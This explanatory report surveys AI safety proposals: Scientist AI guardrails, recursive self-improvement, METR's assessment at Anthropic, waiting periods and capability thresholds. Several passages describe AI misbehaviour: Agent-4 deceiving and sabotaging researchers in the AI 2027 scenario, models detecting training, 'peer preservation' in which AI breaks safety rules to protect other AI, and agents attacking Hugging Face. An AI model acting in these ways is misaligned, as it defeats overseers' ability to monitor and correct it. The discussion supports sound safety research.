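A theory gets more weight if it is simple and makes the observed data likely. Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would learn to propose plausible ones and approximate the weighted sum of all the theories' predictions. That sum has a single correct value, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and his co-authors therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, whereas they see evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as they grow.

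*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly, or an Explainer can first suggest relevant statements, like steps in a proof, for the Predictor to consider.

Before training, software would convert each text into a record of who claimed what, a step Bengio and his co-authors call contextualization. If a website claims that a herb cures migraine, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. The Predictor would instead learn that the website made the claim, and would separately estimate whether the herb works. A plea such as "don't switch me off" would also be recorded as something somebody wrote, which the Predictor would be trained to explain rather than repeat. Bengio and his co-authors set out what contextualization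 must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm.

Their other requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true after release, they would be training the model to cause events as well as foresee them. The Predictor may still estimate what would happen if it published a forecast. But developers could not use the actual effects of publishing the forecast to adjust the Predictor or to choose between saved versions of it. They could use what happened after release only as ordinary data in a later training run.

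### An action the guardrail refuses

Besides answering scientists' questions, Scientist AI could check what agents want to do. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a company's payment servers, and the company refuses any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a long outage. During a test, memory use briefly jumped. The system considers three explanations, with invented figures:

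| Explanation | Weight before the test | Chance of the jump | Weight after the test | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test machine was busy | 90% | 10% | 75% | 0.1% |
| The patch wastes memory | 8% | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| The patch contains hostile code | 2% | 30% | 5% | 30% |

To get the new weights, the system multiplies each old weight by the chance of the jump, which gives 0.09, 0.024 and 0.006, and divides each by their total, 0.12. The estimated risk is then

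0.75 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2%.

This is over the limit, so the guardrail blocks the patch. About three quarters of the risk comes from an explanation that is probably false, and a system that relied only on the most likely explanation would have estimated 0.1% and installed the patch. Before the test, the same sum was 0.85%, and the guardrail would have let the patch through.

The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. If the servers have a 0.5% chance of an outage without the patch, installing it multiplies the odds by about four, and a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block it. If the old software is faulty and the chance of an outage without the patch is 1.5%, the odds rise by only a third and the guardrail allows the patch. Bengio and colleagues warn that their analysis assumes doing nothing is the cautious option, which isn't true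 of a server that badly needs repair.

Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing a disaster, every action stays under a 1% limit, but the agent has about a 60% chance of causing at least one disaster. Bengio and his co-authors suggest giving the system a total risk budget across its actions, but leave the details to later work.

### What the safety proof covers

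A theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set level even with the guardrail on. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the ideal one. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

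The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and his co-authors think C is small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors, and that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 people for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

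The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and the chance of harm can change enormously if they aren't. If the Predictor has a 1% chance of a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, and that blind spot causes all 10,000 errors, the chance of harm is about 1%. The theorem covers only errors that come from hidden goals, so it doesn't apply if the blind spot comes from too little data.

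Nobody can calculate R or C directly. If testers found many dangerous Predictors in one band, that would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents that use a Predictor as a component, which are the systems companies are most likely to buy.

It is also unknown how much performance Scientist AI would lose. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization adds information to the training data and removes none, so a Predictor could in principle match an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. They present equal performance as an engineering requirement and have not yet tested whether a Predictor can meet it.

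### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month Nvidia donated computing power, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

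In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, either by setting some of them to zero or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing at the time. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. This is worrying because developers sometimes zero numbers in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently.

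The experiment helps explain why LawZero wants a different kind of system, but it doesn't test that system. The page had no results for a working Scientist AI, but it was incomplete and also omitted the 2026 safety paper. The paper leaves measuring contextualization and the Predictor's caution to future work. On the published evidence, Scientist AI in late 2026 was a detailed design with a conditional proof.

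Scale is another difficulty. Bengio told the Guardian, in an interview relayed by TRT World, that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore hopes to demonstrate its method on a smaller system and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a much larger one. If agents improve faster than the guardrail does, the guardrail could be outdated before it is ready.

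LawZero has not decided what it will eventually sell. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a tool to attach to other companies' models, and that a rival to ChatGPT or Claude might follow. So for now, the best-developed alternative to agents is mainly a plan to make agents safer. The 2025 paper already listed this use, and it is a sensible one for a small budget, but adding a guardrail to agents does not move the industry away from building them.

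### Why tools turn into agents

In his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the independent writer Gwern Branwen predicted that AI systems that only predict and advise would lose out to agents. He based this on arguments about cost and intelligence.

One argument for building agents is that human approval adds delay and labor costs. If a task takes 200 steps and an AI system needs two seconds for each, it finishes in about seven minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the task takes another 100 minutes, and the company has to pay the person for that time. Approving only the ten riskiest steps would add just five minutes, which may be worthwhile if somebody can identify those steps. The argument is strongest for work like programming, where a company can test the result afterwards. It is much weaker for a decision about surgery, where half a minute of a doctor's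 time is minor compared with the harm from a mistake.

Branwen's more fundamental argument, about intelligence, is that choosing which data to examine, which calculation to run next or which experiment to try is itself a kind of action. A system that learns to make these choices well should give better answers than one that passively receives data, even if people only want answers from it. Later developments partly support this. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how developers reward models for taking a series of actions that solves a mathematics or coding problem. On one test of real software engineering tasks, the best score rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024.

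Bengio and his co-authors answer that a system can help choose experiments without being an agent. Suppose two equally likely theories both predict that a chemical will turn blue when heated, but only one predicts that it will dissolve in alcohol. Testing it in alcohol can distinguish the theories, while heating it can't. A Predictor can supply the probabilities, and a person or a simple program can pick the more informative test. This works for a single experiment, but no published comparison settles whether it can compete with a system that has practised thousands of long investigations.

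Even if pure predictors turn out to be as capable as agents, their users can turn them into agents. As Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025, a user can ask the system what to do to achieve a goal, carry out its suggestion, report what happened, and ask again. A short program can do this without a person. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in such a loop. Auto-GPT often got stuck because GPT-4 was not good enough at long tasks. A better predictor would make a better agent. The guardrail could block harmful steps, but anyone with a copy of the whole system can remove the guardrail. So a non-agentic model stays non-agentic only while somebody controls access to it, and publishing its parameters would give up that control.

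### What companies sold and what people used

In 2025 the leading developers turned agents into products. OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser, in January, and Anthropic later released Claude Code, a programming agent. In December Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. In a McKinsey survey that year, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with them.

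The public mostly used AI differently. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities studied ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025 and classed about half as requests for information or advice. Another 40% asked for a piece of work, such as a draft letter, which the user could read before using. Most of this is close to what Karnofsky described. But in Anthropic's usage data, the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. The earlier figures fit Branwen's prediction for business software, and the ChatGPT study shows that advice remained a very large market.

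Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories still bet on autonomous agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. In June 2026, Canada's AI minister, who supports LawZero, described its work as oversight for "the agentic systems being deployed by frontier labs worldwide," according to Patriquin.

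Agents are spreading in science too, the field where Bengio has argued most strongly that they are unnecessary. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, describes systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. ARIA calls these systems "early shoots". They are not yet evidence that agents do better science than a predictor working with people, but research funders are going ahead without that evidence.

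Some buyers have become more cautious. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and that a researcher at the accounting firm KPMG sees a widening gap in trust. Their caution could create demand for guardrails, but companies still sell agents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and then released more capable models.

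### Which parts of the choice are still open

The leading companies have already chosen to make their general-purpose frontier models agents. They train these models for long tasks, sell products that perform such tasks, and have customers who have reorganised their work around those products. A ban like the one Aguirre proposes would now take working products away from paying customers, whereas in 2012 it would have disrupted almost nothing because no general agents existed.

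Developers can restrict an agent more easily than they can replace it with a system that has no goals. They can take away a model's internet access, tools or permission to spend money within hours, and OpenAI did cut off internet access during training in 2026. Removing any goals a model has picked up in training is much harder, and a system without goals, such as the Predictor Bengio describes, would need new data and a new training run.

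The choice is more open for particular uses, where a buyer can limit what a system does without the whole industry having to change. A hospital can buy a system that estimates the chance of a disease and leaves treatment to its doctors. A grid operator can require a proof that a change is safe before software alters the flow of power. In both cases a short delay is acceptable, an error could kill people, and the buyer can write the limit into a contract.

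The most valuable remaining use of a Predictor may be checking other AI systems. Companies now mostly use ordinary language models for this, and these may share the faults of the models they watch. *AI Safety* mentions "peer preservation," in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. A monitor with no goals would have no reason to do this, and a company could add one without giving up its agents. A monitor as capable as the agent could need as much computing power to run, and more if it considers several explanations for each action. A developer could test whether the extra computing is worthwhile by running a Predictor and an ordinary monitor on the same agents and comparing how many harmful actions each one catches.

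## Letting AI systems build their successors

A company that has built AI agents can use them for its own research. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Developers can hand over this work in stages. A company could let a model write code but leave experiments to people, let it run experiments that people have chosen, or let it plan and train its own successor.

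### How the loop works

One round of the loop has four steps:

1. A developer finishes training a model and gives its staff access to copies of it.
2. The copies write software, suggest changes to the design or training of the next model, and test those changes on small models.
3. The developer builds the changes that work into the next model.
4. The next model does the same work better, or costs less to run, so the company can run more copies on the same chips.

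People still take part in every step of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its successor without human involvement, and says the company has not reached that point.

Handing research over to AI systems can speed it up, which leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. A model that helps train its successor may also pass on its own faults. Anthropic fears that the rare faults of today's models could compound over several generations until people lose control, but it also thinks capable models could solve safety problems that people have not.

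### When the loop speeds up

A loop of this kind can also slow down. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the remaining problems may get harder as fast as the AI researchers improve. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility for a company whose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Its progress can come only from software, meaning better designs and training methods. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company needs half the computing power for the same performance, so it can run twice as many AI researchers.

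Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. The second requires twice as much work, but the AI researchers now work 2ʳ times as fast, so it takes 12 × 2/2ʳ months.

| r | Software efficiency after the first doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth doubling |
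|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 13.8 months | 20.9 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 10.4 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.4 | 2.6 times | 9.1 months | 4.0 months |

If r stayed above 1 forever, progress would become infinitely fast within a few years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what a chip can do, though nobody knows where that limit is.

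Economists estimate r by comparing growth in a field's research with growth in its efficiency. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and a colleague estimated it at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded from evidence of this kind that r could well exceed 1 for AI research. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide for a developer to predict whether its loop would accelerate or fade. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one.

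### What could hold it back

The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power, so on a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers would have to queue for the same machines. Past estimates of r come from years when companies were also buying many more chips, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Researchers replaced it easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

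If pretraining a new model takes three months, a full round of building a successor takes at least that long, although a company can improve an existing model with further training in the meantime.

People also limit how fast research can go. If AI systems did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic's staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The work left to people may also be the most important, such as deciding which problems to study and which results to trust. Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which rarely requires a flash of insight.

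Some of these delays are useful. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* points out that progress now depends on more computing power, and that waiting for it moderates the race between companies. If AI systems could keep building better successors through software improvements alone, companies would no longer have to wait.

### What the developers report

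Anthropic has published more about AI-led research than its rivals, but its figures measure quite different things.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Rewards quantity over quality |
| Staff estimates of their own output | 4 times as much as without AI (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
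| Speed-up of a small training program | 52 times, against 4 times for a skilled person in four to eight hours | Depends on how slow the program was at the start |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models did the rating |

The last row comes from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. People still supervised the work, so "leads" means less than it seems to.

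The eightfold increase in code is also hard to interpret. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has analysed it under assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. If engineers spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase would then mean either that Claude has also taken over much of the other work, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing.

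Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring research itself. In one, the company gave Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

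The other test looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A model that could see how the work turned out judged whether Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. The best Claude model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, its models won only about 20% of the time. Claude seems useful for catching mistakes, but these results are poor evidence that it could direct research alone.

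OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

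Both companies sell these systems, and impressive figures help them attract customers and investors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts had implied. Naam could not run the same check on Anthropic, which had not released comparable data.

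### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

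The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The 1.9 figure also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate with fewer of these models was about 1.7, according to Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

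METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because staff answered with little thought and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

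Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but no payment from them, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Still, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

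A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. The doubling could be a one-time gain from good programming agents, after which research continues at the new speed. If AI did half of the research instantly, the pace would double, but a tenfold increase would require AI to do 90% of it instantly. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

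METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more data, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the study. That possibility is a reason to prepare, but one year of noisy data isn't enough to tell compounding growth from a single jump.

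### Taking the work back

Anthropic could stop using Claude for research within an afternoon by changing who has access to it, but working without it afterwards would be much harder. In Anthropic's collection of staff comments, one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

A developer can become locked in to using AI without any new architecture or training run, because each month its staff get less practice at building systems themselves and Claude adds code that few people have read closely. The developer could limit the problem by having staff regularly build and repair important systems without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But this would take up working time, and the developer would benefit only if it ever had to switch the AI off.

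### The branch in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to build the next. By September 2027, its newest model, Agent-4, makes about a year of ordinary progress every week, and people can barely follow its work.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its internal numbers, as though it had been sabotaging the work. Other tests suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is strong but not conclusive. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the public is outraged. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China's leading developer about two months behind.

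The story has two endings, depending on how the committee votes. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts and then shuts down Agent-4, and the company returns to models that reason in readable English. According to *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), the race ending leads to an AI system killing everyone with a bioweapon, and the slowdown ending to a small committee controlling a superintelligence that brings great prosperity and could keep the committee in power.

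The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely either ending is. Pethokoukis finds the economics behind the group's later scenario unconvincing, and Naam's data count against the speed of this one. But it shows a plausible weakness in relying on warning signs. The committee gets its warning only after AI has taken over nearly all the research, when stopping would mean giving up the most and the rival is close. Even then, the vote happens only because the testers noticed the effect of the noise.

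### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a limit that would apply even without a warning sign. In September 2026, he argued for slowing the improvement of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but rejected a complete halt to AI development. He described two waiting periods on the same day that he announced a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model.

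Anthropic has adopted the first as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The company may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The second would be a legal requirement for all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to work on the next generation, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, but developers could use the model for safety work immediately.

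If every model had to wait before helping to build its successor, a 60-day period would allow at most about six generations a year, a 90-day period about four, and Anthropic's 14-day period about 26. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. If building each successor took 90 days after the wait ended, a 60-day period would allow about 2.4 generations a year.

None of these periods limits how much each generation can improve. Six generations that each raise capability by half would make a model about 11 times as capable on some measure (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4), while four that each triple it would make the model 81 times as capable. A waiting period could even encourage larger steps, because a company delayed 60 days for each new generation would have a reason to save up improvements and release them together. Larger steps would be a problem for Shah and colleagues' safety plan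 at Google DeepMind, which depends on small ones.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a different proposal for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Such limits would restrict the size of each advance in capability, but regulators would need a reliable measure of intelligence above the human level.

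Waiting also delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model complete work that would take 120 days without AI. With the new model, the same work would have taken 40 days, so the wait delays progress by 20 days.

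Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting-period rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He calculates that if reaching a critical level of ability takes six more generations of Claude, 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

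The waiting period may be more useful for inspecting a model before it can influence its successor than for gaining calendar time, which is what these calculations measure. In *AI 2027*, 60 days might have been enough for the testers to discover Agent-4's deception before it began work on the next system. The period would help only if developers spent it testing and were willing to extend the wait if the results were bad.

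### Exemptions, small steps and checks

The exemption for safety work makes sense because it gives safety researchers the best model before anyone else has it. But safety and capability research overlap. A tool that finds errors in code a model writes makes the model easier to supervise, and also provides a better reward signal for training the next model to program. Ordinary business work can overlap with research too. If a new model rewrites software to make Claude cheaper to run for customers, the same software could make research cheaper. If the rule is based on the purpose of the work, what the model may do would often depend on how the developer describes each project.

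A law that covers only a "much more capable" model would also need a way to add up small improvements. Suppose the law applies to any model at least 50% better than the one before. A company could release five models, each 10% better than the last, and end up with one 61% better without having to wait (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. They would also have to decide when the waiting period starts, because companies save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the final week may be nearly as good as the finished version.

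Outsiders would struggle to see whether a company was complying. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A company's internal use of a finished model is even easier to conceal, because the model can run in a data centre that already serves customers.

Independent evaluators working inside the company could check its computer logs to see which teams had used the new model and how much. METR's study suggests this is practical, because Anthropic showed METR records of spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research, according to thezvi. But Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. A law could let companies keep their research methods secret while requiring them to let evaluators publish whether the companies had kept to the waiting period.

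Logs would be better evidence of who used a model than of why they used it. So the easiest rule to check would be that only a named safety team may use the new model during the wait, and only on separate computers. This rule would also be a greater burden on the company, because the rest of its staff could not use the model even for work unrelated to building its successor.

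## Setting capability thresholds in advance

A capability threshold applies only to models that reach a stated level of ability, whereas a waiting period applies to every new frontier model. The developer commits in advance that if a model can do a certain thing, it will put certain safeguards in place before training the model further, using it or selling it. Holden Karnofsky calls these if-then commitments.

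People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree in advance on which safeguards a dangerous capability should trigger. An engineer who thinks AI is at least twenty years from helping anyone build a biological weapon can accept strict safeguards for any system that can, because she expects them to impose no burden until then. A colleague who expects such a system next year wants the same rule. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

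### From a definition to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity.

A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. The definition can't settle every case because words like "many" are open to argument.

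OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Experts investigate further if necessary. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. They also treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone with better tools may later get the same model to do more.

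According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra had seen the material in training, so they built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

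The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical.

The panel also reviews the safeguards, which must work against both hostile users and a model that acts without permission. In tests with requests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. To catch unauthorised actions, OpenAI uses software that inspects the model's internal numbers at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring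 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

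### A standard written late

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the High standard over many pages but has nothing comparable for Critical. OpenAI expected to add that detail before any of its models reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later it had a model that might be Critical, and on 18 August it still described revising the framework as a future task.

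OpenAI wrote stricter security rules for Astra, paused the work that did not meet them and continued the rest. The company can argue that it kept its commitment, since it specified new safeguards before it concluded that Astra was Critical. But it wrote them after seeing the model and with a release approaching, which a commitment made in advance should prevent. The September announcement also gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether refusing 80% of the forbidden requests would have been enough.

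OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a much better example of an if-then commitment, because it specifies the trigger, the people who respond, the action and the deadline. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

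### Three companies' frameworks

The three leading American developers differ in what a threshold triggers and in who judges whether a model has reached it.

| Company | What a threshold triggers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
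| Anthropic (until February 2026) | A stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | An early alarm, then a plan, then a written argument that release is safe | Google's internal councils |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version relies more on published reports about the risks of the company's models and weakens the earlier pledge to pause.

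Google DeepMind's early alarm is meant to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level, so that the company has time to prepare. If ability doubles every four months and the alarm goes off at half the dangerous level, the company has four months. OpenAI also promises to start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but Astra's case suggests that OpenAI started on the Critical safeguards too late.

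The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that a model at a Critical level of persuasion could presumably convince people that it was not at that level. The mistake might therefore be hard to correct.

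OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own caution achieves less once another developer has released a model with the same dangerous capability.

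### What happened when models reached thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter protections and continued development. It applied the protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not confirmed that the model could.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as having High capability in biology, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The company had announced its preparations in June, and it released the product with extra safeguards. Development continued.

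In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It again added safeguards and continued development, strengthening the safeguards with each later model. Astra reached the next threshold about seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex, so a company that waits to reach one threshold before planning for the next may have little time.

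Treating a model as dangerous when the tests are inconclusive is sensible, because a company that waited for proof could release a dangerous model while its testers were still arguing about the results. In these early cases, the precaution also placed a fairly small burden on the company, since it could still sell the product with the safeguards in place.

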